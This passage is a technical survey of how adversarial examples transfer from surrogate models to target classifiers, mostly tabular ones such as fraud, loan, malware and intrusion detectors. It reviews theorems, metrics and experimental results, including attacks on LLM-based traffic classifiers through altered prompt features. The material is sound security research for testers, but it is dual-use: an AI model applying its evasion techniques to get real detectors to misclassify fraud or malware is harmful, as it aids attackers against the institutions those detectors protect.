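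If *a* is a fixed feature, meaning the attacker cannot change it, he must lower *b* by more than 0.50 to fool the surrogate and by more than 0.667 to fool the target. The cosine of 0.96 doesn't predict this gap. For *b* alone, the gradients point the same way and the cosine is 1, but the target gives *b* a smaller weight. Changing *b* never fools a target that ignores it, such as one with the score $a - 0.6$, although that target's cosine with the surrogate over both features is 0.6. A tester should therefore delete the fixed features from both gradients before comparing them.

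### Curved models

For a curved model, the gradient takes the place of the weights and varies from row to row. Demontis and colleagues approximate the target's loss by a straight line near the original row. If the attacker takes a Euclidean step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell} \cdot \nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|_2} = \varepsilon\, S\, R$$

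where $\ell$ is the target's loss and $\hat{\ell}$ the surrogate's. The first factor, $S = \|\nabla\ell\|_2$, is the target's sensitivity to changes in the row. Under another kind of budget the norm changes too, and for the linear target above it takes the values in the last column of the table. The second factor is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$R = \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell} \cdot \nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|_2\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2}$$

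A third quantity, which does not appear in the formula for $\Delta\ell$, is the variability of the surrogate's loss:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat{\ell}^{\,2}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat{\ell}\,\big]^2$$

The averages are taken over surrogates trained on different samples $D$ from the same distribution. If a row's losses on three such surrogates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the variance is below 0.01, while losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 have a variance of 0.43. In the second case, the attack may be exploiting a chance pattern in one training sample that the target is unlikely to have learned.

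Demontis and colleagues tested these quantities on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained six kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version, using 5,900 images for each target and another 5,900 for each surrogate. When the attack could use the target's own gradient, the simpler version of each kind had a smaller $S$ and made fewer errors under attack. Higher alignment went with a higher ratio of errors under a transferred attack to errors under a full-knowledge attack. Simpler surrogates had lower variability and on average produced attacks that transferred better, even when trained on a fifth of the images.

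The main findings also held on a dataset of Android apps, which is closer to tabular data. Each app has 5,000 binary features, and the attacker could change up to 30 of them from zero to one in a malicious app. A tester can calculate $S$, $V$ and $R$ without running an attack, but $S$ and $V$ are comparable only between models trained by the same method. For example, logistic regression had the largest $S$ on the digits but was not the easiest model to fool. A tester can use $R$ to compare surrogates of any kind, but an attacker cannot calculate it without the target's gradient.

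These averages over many rows may not help an attacker who has only one. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) point out that a single example transfers exactly when the target's boundary separates it from the original row. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images of digits, then trained 100 target networks that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. The share of targets fooled varied little between examples made from the same image (standard deviation 0.02) and much more across the whole set (0.18). They conclude that an attacker who cannot see the target's parameters cannot predict whether a given example will work, and that transfer is a poor tool for an attacker who must succeed.

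This conclusion may be too strong. Their attack was designed to stop very close to the surrogate's boundary, like the step of 0.41, and going further would probably have made success more predictable. The differences between images also suggest that an attacker who can choose his starting row, such as a fraudster with many stolen cards, could look for one that is easy to attack.

### Moving towards the other class's average

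An attacker may not need a surrogate's gradient at all. Tramèr and colleagues study an attack that moves a row along the line between the average rows of the two classes. On loan data, for example, it would move a bad borrower from the average defaulter towards the average borrower who repays. With $y$ for the class, +1 or −1, and $\delta$ for half the difference between the class averages, the change is

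$$v = -\varepsilon\, y\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}$$

Their theorem covers classifiers of the form $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ is a fixed transformation of the row. A neural network has this form if $\phi$ stands for everything before its last layer. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class averages after the transformation, and $\Delta$ the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$. The theorem makes two assumptions:

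- $\Delta$ is positive and much larger than the classifier's error rate.
- The transformation roughly preserves the direction of the change. If $\phi(x+v) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}$, where $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$ is at right angles to $\delta_\phi$ and equally long, then on average $-y\alpha \ge 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}|\beta|$.

The change then fools the classifier with a probability above zero. The theorem gives no stronger lower bound, so it guarantees very little about the share of rows an attacker could flip.

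The second assumption also appears to contain a mistake. The proof bounds the cosine between $w$ and $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$ by $1 - \Delta$, but this cosine can be as large as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. For example, if $w$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $\delta_\phi$ points along the first axis, $\Delta$ is 0.6 and the other cosine is 0.8, which exceeds the proof's bound of 0.4. Replacing $1-\Delta$ with $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$ would make the assumption stricter, except for a linear model of the original features, where $\beta$ is zero and the change has no effect.

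The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. On images of 3s and 7s, the same shift cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%, and a neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network did not satisfy the second assumption, but its accuracy still fell from 99.9% to 76%. On the Android data, changing on average fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features reduced a linear model's accuracy from over 94% to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

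### A task where attacks do not transfer

Tramèr and colleagues then built a task in which two accurate models can each be fooled but do not share adversarial examples. They altered two pixels at the centre of each image so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model does not use them. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the product predicts the digit perfectly. Attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time before the change. Afterwards, the usual gradient attack fooled only the linear model, and changing whether the two signs matched fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine both changes to fool both models.

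Tabular data could contain similar patterns. Suppose a payment is suspicious when the card and the shop come from different countries, but neither country is suspicious on its own. A tree can learn this by testing one column after the other, but a linear surrogate with a separate weight for each country cannot. An attack on the surrogate would therefore make the countries match only by chance.

### Directions that fool many models

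Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, study whether adversarial directions transfer between models, which is a weaker question than whether a particular change transfers. They call a direction adversarial for a model at some row if moving the row far enough in that direction, with no limit on the distance, changes a correct decision.

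The first result applies to training data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. The max-margin classifier is the one that separates the classes with the widest gap. Moving a positive training row against its weights $w^*$, or a negative row along them, eventually fools every linear classifier that separates the data, because the cosine in the linear formula is always positive. The proof uses the fact that the max-margin weights are a sum over the training rows, $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, with $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. A separating classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ has $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) > 0$ for every row. Multiplying each inequality by $\alpha_i$ and summing over the rows cancels the $b$ term and leaves $w \cdot w^* > 0$.

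Two linear classifiers can both separate the classes perfectly and still have perpendicular weight vectors. Suppose the data has only two rows, (1, 1) in the positive class and (−1, −1) in the negative class. One model can use only the first feature and another only the second. An attack that changes only the feature one model uses has no effect on the other, but shifting a row far enough toward the opposite class along the max-margin direction, which changes both features equally, fools both models.

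Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of $n$ rows. Each must classify at least a share $1-\rho$ of its own sample correctly and with a score of at least 1 in size. No row is longer than $R$ and no weight vector longer than $B$, and neither model has a constant term. The two training processes must also be independent. With probability at least $1 - 4/n^2$, one direction then works against both models for at least

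$$(1-2\rho)\,n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

rows of each sample. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $BR = 10$, the guarantee covers about 4,790 rows out of 10,000, but for samples of 1,000 rows the expression is negative and guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing once $\rho$ reaches one half, so it is of little use for data on which the models are often wrong or unsure.

### From ReLU networks to linear models, but not always back

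A ReLU is a neural network unit that replaces negative values with zero. Charles and colleagues consider networks with one layer of ReLUs, no negative output weights, and a positive threshold above which the network predicts the positive class. The rows that such a network labels negative form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Like every convex region, it is the overlap of half-spaces, each consisting of everything on one side of a flat boundary.

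The shared direction runs from any negative training row to any positive one. It is adversarial for every network of this kind that classifies both rows correctly, at every row the network correctly labels negative. The positive row lies outside at least one of the half-spaces that bound the negative region, so moving far enough in that direction from any point inside the region leaves the same half-space. A linear classifier's negative region is a half-space, so the direction also fools linear classifiers, provided the training data are linearly separable. The result covers only attacks on rows labeled negative. If the positive class is refusal, it applies to an attacker who wants a good applicant refused, but not to a refused applicant who wants a loan.

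The direction that fools linear models need not fool the networks. Take positive rows at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative row at (0, −1). The max-margin classifier uses only the second feature, so its direction from the negative row is straight up. A ReLU network can instead label a row negative whenever its first feature lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is correct for all three rows. Moving straight up from (0, −1) never leaves that strip. Moving towards (1, 1) does, and also crosses the linear boundary. (The network printed in the paper mislabels two of its own three rows, but this one proves the claim.)

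Experiments with 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on 10,000 digit images, agree with the theory. Attacks made on the networks fooled the linear models much more often than random changes did, while attacks made on the linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often than random changes did. These results are consistent with Demontis and colleagues' advice to use simple surrogates, because they compared simpler and more complex versions of the same learning method. Their advice is to regularise a surrogate, whatever its type, and doesn't imply that a linear surrogate is better than a neural network.

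### Must accurate classifiers share adversarial examples?

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes assumptions about the data but none about the type of classifier. It assumes that a generator $g$ produces every row from a list $z$ of independent, normally distributed random numbers. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change in $z$ makes only a limited change in the row. In the simplest case, moving $z$ by a distance of 1 never moves the row by more than $L$.

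Let two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of rows, and let the share that the first assigns to any class be at most $\frac{1}{2} - \delta$. Then the share of rows for which a single change of length at most $\eta$ alters both decisions is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

A change of length $2L$ is therefore enough for at least a fraction $0.83 - 2\delta$ of rows. How small this change is depends on the data. If a smooth generator produces each row from a hundred or more random numbers, the change can be much shorter than the row itself.

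As stated, the theorem barely applies to binary classifiers. The shares of two classes add up to 1, so both can be at most $\frac{1}{2} - \delta$ only if the classes are equal and $\delta$ is zero. Fawzi and colleagues say that the condition only simplifies the statement and that a general version follows in the same way. Even then, a small $\delta$ guarantees little for a rare class. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, two detectors can disagree on only 1% of payments and yet catch entirely different frauds, so there is no fraud caught by both that an attack could hide. The theorem also guarantees only that some change fools both models, and an attack on one model may find a different change that does not transfer.

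### Either a transferable attack or a defence

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, replace assumptions about the data with limits on computing power, measured as the size of the circuit needed to run a procedure. For any size $S$, suppose that circuits of size $\sqrt{S}/(4\log S)$ can learn a classification task and that circuits of size at most $S$ can run the learned model. At least one of the following then exists:

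- A transferable attack of size on the order of $S$. It produces a batch of inputs that every defender much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$ often gets wrong and cannot reliably tell from a natural batch.
- A defence of size on the order of $S$. It publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging inputs. Against every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, the model limits its errors or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

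The proof models attack and defence as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The game has a value, and each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only a few circuits. If the value favours the attacker, the attacker's mixture is the transferable attack. If it favours the defender, the defender's mixture becomes part of the defence, which flags some inputs when the mixture and the published model disagree. This last step works only because each input has one correct label.

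The guarantees can be weak. With one choice of constants, the attack causes an error rate of 21%, while the defence only has to keep the error rate under attack to 54%, which is worse than tossing a coin, or make the flag rates differ by 0.001. The result also doesn't determine which alternative holds for a given task. A bank usually has far more computing power than a loan applicant, so it would want the defence. But the result may guarantee only an attack by someone with far more computing power than the bank.

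### What changes for tables

The formula $\varepsilon S R$ wrongly predicts that no attack transfers to trees, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes $S = 0$. In the invented loan example, after one step of the gradient attack on the bank's logistic regression, the application lists an income of 2,600 euros and a request for 11,000. The logistic regression still gives a score of 0.47, which means refusal. The score from the ensemble of two trees drops from 0.55 to 0.38, which means approval, because income has passed the split at 2,500 euros. An attack on a smooth model can therefore fool a tree ensemble before it fools the model it was made for.

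Demontis and colleagues saw the same effect in random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Attacks that changed almost every pixel a little fooled the forests easily, probably because they crossed a split on most paths through the trees. For example, one tree separated 8s from 9s by testing whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the Android data, where the attack changed only a few features. An attacker who can change three fields on a loan form is closer to the Android case.

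The theorems of Fawzi and colleagues and of Gluch and colleagues cover any classifier, including trees. The argument of Charles and colleagues extends to any model with a convex region for one class, such as a single rule that refuses large requests from applicants with low incomes, but tree ensembles rarely have such a region. Tramèr and colleagues use a form that tree ensembles fit, with one zero-or-one column per leaf as $\phi$, but they did not check whether trees satisfy their second assumption.

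Discrete features can help or hinder transfer. In the linear example with *a* fixed, if *b* can change only in steps of 0.25, the smallest drop that fools the surrogate is 0.75, which also fools the target. Categories are a serious problem for Fawzi and colleagues' bound, because a generator that produces a category has to jump from one value to another somewhere. With a zero-or-one column for each value, that jump has a length of 1.41, so the bound guarantees nothing about shorter changes. Tramèr and colleagues rounded their altered Android rows to zeros and ones, so their attack still worked with at least this simple kind of discreteness.

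None of these results requires the attacker to leave fixed features unchanged or obey a table's rules. Demontis and colleagues ignore even each column's range when they derive the formula. The average row of a class may be impossible, as Tramèr and colleagues note for malware. Following Charles and colleagues' directions may require an implausible value, such as an income of nine million euros, and Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit any input. Only Fawzi and colleagues' proof leads to a row that the generator could have produced. If the generator always obeyed the table's rules, that row would too, but changing the original row into it might still require lowering the applicant's age.

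Rules can also improve transfer. If *a* may never exceed *b* in the linear example, the step from (1, 1) that works best against the surrogate breaks the rule, because it lowers *b* faster than *a*. The best permitted step lowers both equally, and both models change their decisions when it reaches a length of about 0.404. A tester can account for this by comparing the two models' gradients only along changes that the rules permit.

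The formula needs one more correction when the two models use different features. Tramèr and colleagues describe a thought experiment with two models trained on separate sets of features. An attack tailored to one model would not affect the other, but they expect an attack on a surrogate that uses every feature to transfer to both.

Computed columns can make the cosine misleading. In the earlier loan example with a hidden feature, the cosine over debt and income is 1. But the hidden income gap also depends on stated income and has a weight of 2, so the target's total weight on stated income is −1.5 + 2 = +0.5. The cosine between the surrogate's (2, −1.5) and the target's (2, 0.5) is only 0.63. Moving along the surrogate's gradient fools the surrogate at a Euclidean distance of 0.34 but the target only at 0.65. To get the right cosine, the tester has to change the fields on the form and recalculate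 every column that depends on them.

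## Measuring transfer between tabular models

Comparing gradients can help a tester choose a surrogate, but he has to submit the altered rows to the target to learn how many evade it. The same experiment can yield different success rates, depending on which rows he includes.

### What to count

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 frauds and the target catches 800 of them. The tester attacks those 800 on a surrogate and obtains 600 feasible rows that fool the surrogate. The tester then submits the 600 rows to the target, and 240 also fool it.

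| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate successes that also fool the target | 240 / 600 | 40% |
| Attacked frauds that get past the target | 240 / 800 | 30% |
| Robust accuracy over all frauds | (800 − 240) / 1,000 | 56% |
| Frauds missed under attack, including those missed before it | (200 + 240) / 1,000 | 44% |

A fraudster cares most about the 30%, his chance of disguising a fraud that the target would otherwise catch. A fraud team may care more about the 56%, because it also reflects the 200 frauds that the target missed without any attack. Those 200 are almost half of the frauds counted in the 44%, so calling the 44% the attack's success rate would be misleading.

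Published studies report different measures. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* and Li's *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) report the equivalent of the 30% figure. Djilani and colleagues report robust accuracy. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues report the equivalent of the 44% figure in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) and call it the attack success rate.

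A tester comparing surrogates needs to know both the share of feasible successes that also fool the target and the share of all attacked frauds that get past it. Suppose another surrogate yields only 300 feasible successes, of which 180 fool the target. That is 60% of its successes, compared with 40% for the first surrogate, but only 22.5% of the attacked frauds, compared with 30%.

The tester should also submit to the target feasible rows that failed to fool the surrogate. If the attack produced another 150 of these and 24 fooled the target, the success rate on attacked frauds would rise from 30% to 33%, and robust accuracy would fall to 53.6%. Rows that fool the target but not the surrogate are especially likely when the target is a tree ensemble, as in the earlier loan example.

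### Agreement, repeatability and noise

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses three controls to help explain a transfer result: the surrogate's agreement with the target on unaltered rows, the repeatability of the target's decisions on those rows, and random noise within the attack's budget.

In the fraud example, suppose random changes fool the target on 80 of the 800 frauds. That is a 10% success rate, 20 percentage points below the attack's. If random changes fooled the target on 232 frauds, the gap would be only 1 point, and the attacker would hardly need a surrogate.

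The targets were TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost. The data came from CIC-IDS2017, a set of normal and malicious network traffic with 75 usable features, and N-BaIoT, a set of traffic from connected devices with 114 features. In each of five runs, the target had 2,000 labelled rows, half from each class, and the test set had 1,000 rows. The attack ran 50 PGD steps on a neural network trained on the target's probabilities. It could move each feature by no more than a set budget, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations, and it started only from rows that the target had classified correctly.

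Repeatability was 100% throughout, and agreement was about 98 to 99%. This agreement is weak evidence that the surrogates learned anything specific about their targets. All three targets classified more than 99.5% of unaltered rows correctly, so any surrogate with 99% accuracy would agree with each target on at least 98.5% of rows.

The table shows the gap over noise in percentage points.

| Target | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
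|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | Highest at a budget of 0.20: 38.0 | Highest at 0.30: 54.3 |
| TabICL | 35.1 at 0.05; 0.6 at 0.50 | 0.1 at 0.05; 51.4 at 0.50 |
| XGBoost | Highest at 0.30: 38.5 | Highest at 0.10: 52.0 |

On CIC-IDS2017, the gap between the attack's success rate and that of random noise fell from 0.351 to 0.006 for TabICL as the budget grew, because noise came to fool the model almost as often as the attack did. A tester who looked only at the attack's success rate at a budget of 0.50 would credit the surrogate with errors that random changes also cause. On N-BaIoT, TabICL's gap grew with the budget. A gap near zero can also mean that neither the attack nor the noise works, so a tester should report both rates. For XGBoost on N-BaIoT at a budget of 0.50, for example, the attack succeeded on 64.7% of rows and noise on 26.1%.

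The gaps between the attack and the noise somewhat overstate the surrogate's contribution, because the attack could make larger changes than the noise did. The success rate includes every changed decision, so it doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment treated every feature as mutable and enforced no rules about types or relations. On N-BaIoT, moving each of the 114 features by 0.50 standard deviations gives a Euclidean distance of 5.3. Attackers control far fewer features in practice. Li sorted the columns of five similar traffic datasets by who determines their values, and judged that the sender directly controls between 30 and 56% of them. The rest depend on the other machine, the network or statistics over many connections. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* therefore presents its results as a weakness of the models and doesn't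 claim that anyone could produce the altered traffic.

### Foundation models, neural networks and trees

Djilani and colleagues did enforce the rules of each dataset. They ran CAA on nine models, with full access to each, then submitted the altered rows to all the other models. The nine were five neural networks for tables, a random forest, XGBoost, TabPFNv2 (an earlier version of TabPFN-2.5) and TabICL. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on bad loans and phishing addresses for some of these models. Each column is a target model, and each row is the model they used to create the attack. Where the two match, the attack is direct.

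| Data and attacked model | RLN | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, no attack | 68.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Loans, RLN | 0.0 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
| Loans, VIME | 7.6 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Loans, random forest | 40.3 | 27.5 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| Loans, XGBoost | 30.3 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 24.7 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 9.2 | 22.7 |
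| Loans, TabICL | 32.9 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 10.1 |
| Phishing, no attack | 94.4 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Phishing, RLN | 10.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 63.0 | 17.5 |
| Phishing, VIME | 59.5 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 90.0 | 69.1 |
| Phishing, random forest | 77.8 | 48.3 | 63.0 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 79.2 | 78.8 | 16.3 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 67.2 |
| Phishing, TabICL | 72.5 | 86.5 | 61.3 | 67.9 | 20.3 |

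Some transferred attacks did more damage than a direct attack on the same target. On the loan data, Djilani and colleagues reduced a random forest's robust accuracy to 6.5% with rows made to attack VIME, compared with 27.5% when they attacked the forest directly. A direct CAA attack on a tree model has to rely on CAA's evolutionary search. A lender that tested its forest only with the direct attack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by 21 points.

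Transfer also depended on direction. Attacks made on neural networks usually lowered XGBoost's accuracy by more points than attacks made on XGBoost lowered the networks' accuracy. This was true for 13 of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, which include a third dataset about intensive-care patients. Both exceptions involved TabNet.

The foundation models were good surrogates for XGBoost on some datasets but not on others. On the intensive-care data, attacks made on TabICL and TabPFNv2 cut XGBoost from 80.4% to about 57%, a larger drop than attacks made on the random forest or any of the neural networks caused. On the loan data, attacks made on the same two models left XGBoost at 33 to 37%, while attacks made on VIME and RLN left it at 10 to 12%. Attacks made on the foundation models did little damage to several of the neural networks. On the intensive-care data, for example, attacks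 made on TabPFNv2 cut RLN only from 77.5% to 76.0%.

Attacks made on older kinds of model can also work against foundation models. On phishing addresses, rows made on RLN cut TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%, slightly below the 20.3% from attacking TabICL directly, while rows made on TabPFNv2, another foundation model, left it at 67.2%. An attacker who knows that the target is a foundation model therefore can't assume that another foundation model is the best surrogate.

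STG, another of the neural networks, shows why a tester should count successes on the surrogate separately. On loans, CAA had trouble fooling STG itself, whose accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 52.6%, so there were few successes to carry over to TabPFNv2, which kept an accuracy of 52.1%. That final accuracy makes STG look like a much worse surrogate than RLN, but TabPFNv2 lost about 0.56 points of accuracy for every point STG lost, close to the 0.58 for RLN. This comparison is rough because the published averages don't show whether the same rows fooled both models.

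The averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Attacks made on TabPFNv2 raised VIME's accuracy on phishing addresses from 92.5% to 93.8%, so they corrected more of VIME's errors than they caused. A tester can avoid this confusion by attacking only rows that the target classifies correctly, as in the fraud example.

### When the attacker has only part of the context

A tabular foundation model predicts from labelled rows called its context, so an attacker who has the model and its exact context has a complete copy of the target. Djilani and colleagues compared this attacker with two others who use the same model but different context rows. One has a tenth of the target's context, and the other has 10,000 rows drawn from the same full training set. The figures are again robust accuracies in percent.

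| Data and target | No attack | A tenth of the context | 10,000 rows from the same training set | Exact context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 59.6 | 46.0 | 32.6 | 9.2 |
| Loans, TabICL | 59.6 | 43.4 | 27.9 | 10.1 |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 97.0 | 62.2 | – | 25.4 |
| Phishing, TabICL | 96.7 | 53.5 | – | 20.3 |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| Intensive care, TabICL | 75.5 | 50.4 | 40.3 | 30.5 |

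A larger set of rows from the same distribution helped the attacker more than a small share of the target's own rows. Simonetto and colleagues found the same for ordinary neural networks on loans and phishing addresses. In Djilani and colleagues' figures for loans, the target's exact context cut TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.2%, while other rows from the same distribution cut it to 32.6%, although their text says the other rows were more effective.

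Keeping its context rows private can therefore give a lender some protection, but how much depends on the data. When the attacker lacked the exact context, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy was at least 23 points higher on the loan data than when he had it, but only 5 or 6 points higher on the intensive-care data. When the attacker had a tenth of the context, results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.5 to 12.5 points, so an attacker with one small sample may do much better or worse than average.

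### One step or several

Repeating a gradient step usually makes an attack stronger against the model that supplies the gradient, but Alevcan and colleagues found that it made the attack weaker against a different model. They trained a random forest to detect malware from 30 summary features of Windows programs, such as file size and the number of imported functions, then trained a small neural network on the forest's decisions to serve as the surrogate. They attacked the network with FGSM, which takes one full-size step, and with ten steps of PGD, and tested the altered inputs on the forest.

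The table shows the percentage of programs that the forest misclassified. Without an attack, it was 11.8%.

| Budget per feature, in standard deviations | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| 0.05 | 32.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.10 | 45.4 | 36.2 |
| 0.15 | 52.9 | 43.7 |
| 0.20 | 52.7 | 45.2 |

Alevcan and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. They say PGD follows small bends in the surrogate's decision boundary that the forest doesn't share, while FGSM takes a coarser direction that works on both models. If so, PGD should have fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM did. But working backwards from their reported ratios of the forest's error rate to the surrogate's gives a surrogate error rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, which shows no sign of overfitting. This constant rate also contradicts the paper's text, which says the surrogate's errors rise with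 the budget.

Part of FGSM's advantage comes from making larger changes. FGSM moves every feature by the full limit, while PGD can move a feature back and forth and finish short of the limit. On average, PGD's changes were 21% smaller in Euclidean distance. PGD with a budget of 0.10 moved rows about as far as FGSM would with a budget of 0.078. At those budgets, PGD's error rate was 36% and FGSM's would be roughly 40%. Matching the distances therefore removes more than half of the difference at PGD's budget of 0.10, but most of the difference remains at the largest budgets.

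The reported significance test (p below 0.002) treats the eight budgets as separate observations, although all eight use the same forest, surrogate and programs. The test doesn't show that FGSM would win with another surrogate or dataset.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found almost no difference in how well FGSM and PGD attacks transferred from a six-layer neural network to a random forest that sorts device traffic into 12 classes. With a budget of 0.01 standard deviations, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under FGSM and 26.9% under PGD. PGD was clearly stronger against the network itself, which still classified 95.5% of rows correctly under FGSM and 85.4% under PGD. If Raj and colleagues had tested the forest on only the rows that fooled the network, they would have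 missed most of the forest's errors.

A fall of 73 points after such a small change needs an explanation. Benign traffic makes up 26.9% of the test rows, so the forest would have almost exactly the reported accuracy if it labelled everything benign. But Raj and colleagues say it also failed on benign traffic, which contradicts that explanation. Another possible cause is that the 30 features include each connection's timestamp and identifier. If each attack took place at a particular time during the recording, the forest could have learned those times, and a slight shift in the timestamp could then change its decision. Testing the forest with random noise might show whether any small change has this effect. Raj and colleagues ran this test on all three of their models but give no figures for the forest.

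### Surrogates for language-model classifiers

Some researchers use large language models to classify network traffic. A program writes the features of a connection into a text prompt, and the model outputs a label. The attacker changes the feature values before the program writes the prompt.

Li attacked such classifiers without querying them, using XGBoost, a neural network and logistic regression as surrogates. The attacks could change only the features the sender controls directly. Across eight combinations of language model and dataset, the average success rates were 50.1% with XGBoost, 49.6% with the neural network and 50.5% with logistic regression.

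The differences are larger in some combinations than in these averages. Against Qwen3-8B on one set of device traffic, XGBoost succeeded 59.4% of the time, the neural network 49.9% and logistic regression 40.4%. Against Qwen3-14B on an older dataset, logistic regression did best at 42.2%, followed by XGBoost at 30.3% and the neural network at 25.7%.

Li also tested random changes on LLaMA3-8B as a control, and the results weaken the case that any of the surrogates found a shared weakness. With the usual prompt format, random changes succeeded on 45.2% of the device traffic, about three quarters as often as the XGBoost attack, which succeeded on 60.7%. On another dataset, HIKARI-2021, random changes succeeded on 8.9% and the attack on 12.6%. When Li wrote the features in JSON, a common data format, random changes outperformed the attack by 1.5 percentage points on the device traffic and 12.0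 points on HIKARI-2021. Li concludes that the attack exploits features that both models use, provided the attacker targets the prompt format in use.

Another reason to expect similar results from noise and the XGBoost attack is that much of the attack's final change to the input may be random. Li estimates a gradient by raising each feature by 0.001 of its range and checking whether the loss changes. A tree ensemble's score is flat between splits, so this check will often find no slope, and the feature stays where the attack's random start put it. Li's success rate also counts any reply that doesn't match a known label as an error, so a change can raise the rate without making the language model choose a wrong label.

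The noise control for HIKARI-2021 is also hard to reconcile with Li's main results. LLaMA3-8B misclassified 12.6% of the attacked rows in the control, but 45.8% on average in the main experiment. Li does not explain the difference.

### What recurs and what varies

Trees were poor surrogates for neural networks in both studies that tested them. Li submitted the XGBoost attacks to LightGBM, another implementation of gradient-boosted trees, and to a neural network. The attacks fooled the neural network 1 to 6% of the time on four of the five datasets and 22% of the time on the fifth. They fooled LightGBM more often on every dataset, between 8 and 48% of the time. Li's rough gradient estimate may partly explain the low rates, but Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern with a different attack. An attacker who doesn't know the target's type therefore has some reason to start with a neural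 network as the surrogate.

Attacks that change many features at once also tended to transfer better. Li compared PGD with a greedy attack that picks the single most effective feature at each step. PGD transferred better in all 27 combinations of language model and dataset, and in 9 of the 10 combinations with LightGBM or the neural network. On the device traffic, its average success rate against language models was 54.0%, compared with 0.5% for the greedy attack. The one exception was a LightGBM model that agreed with the XGBoost surrogate on 98% of rows, so a feature that was decisive for one was probably decisive for the other. FGSM's advantage over PGD in Alevcan and colleagues' experiment may have a similar cause, since FGSM moves every feature by the full amount. Attacks that change many features aren't available to someone who can change only a few, such as a loan applicant who controls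 three fields.

Agreement on unaltered rows did not reliably predict whether attacks would transfer between different kinds of model. Li's XGBoost surrogate agreed with the neural network on 81 to 88% of rows and with the language models on only 25 to 68%. But attacks built on the surrogate fooled the language models far more often than they fooled the neural network, perhaps because those models are sensitive to almost any change in the prompt.

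In Djilani and colleagues' tests, the best surrogate varied with the dataset, even when the models and the attack stayed the same. The surrogate that did the most damage to XGBoost was VIME on loans, TabTransformer on phishing addresses and TabICL on intensive care. Attacks made on RLN also varied in effect, lowering XGBoost's accuracy by 56 points on loans, 40 on phishing addresses and 10 on intensive care. A tester therefore can't assume that a surrogate that worked on one dataset will work on another.

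The effect of the budget depended on the target. On Li's device traffic, increasing the budget from 0.01 to 0.50 of each feature's range raised the success rate against language models only from 46.6% to 58.3%. On HIKARI-2021, the same increase raised LightGBM's error rate from 34.7% to 52.6%. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* found that a larger budget could widen or close the gap between an attack and noise. A result at a single budget is therefore a weak basis for ranking models.

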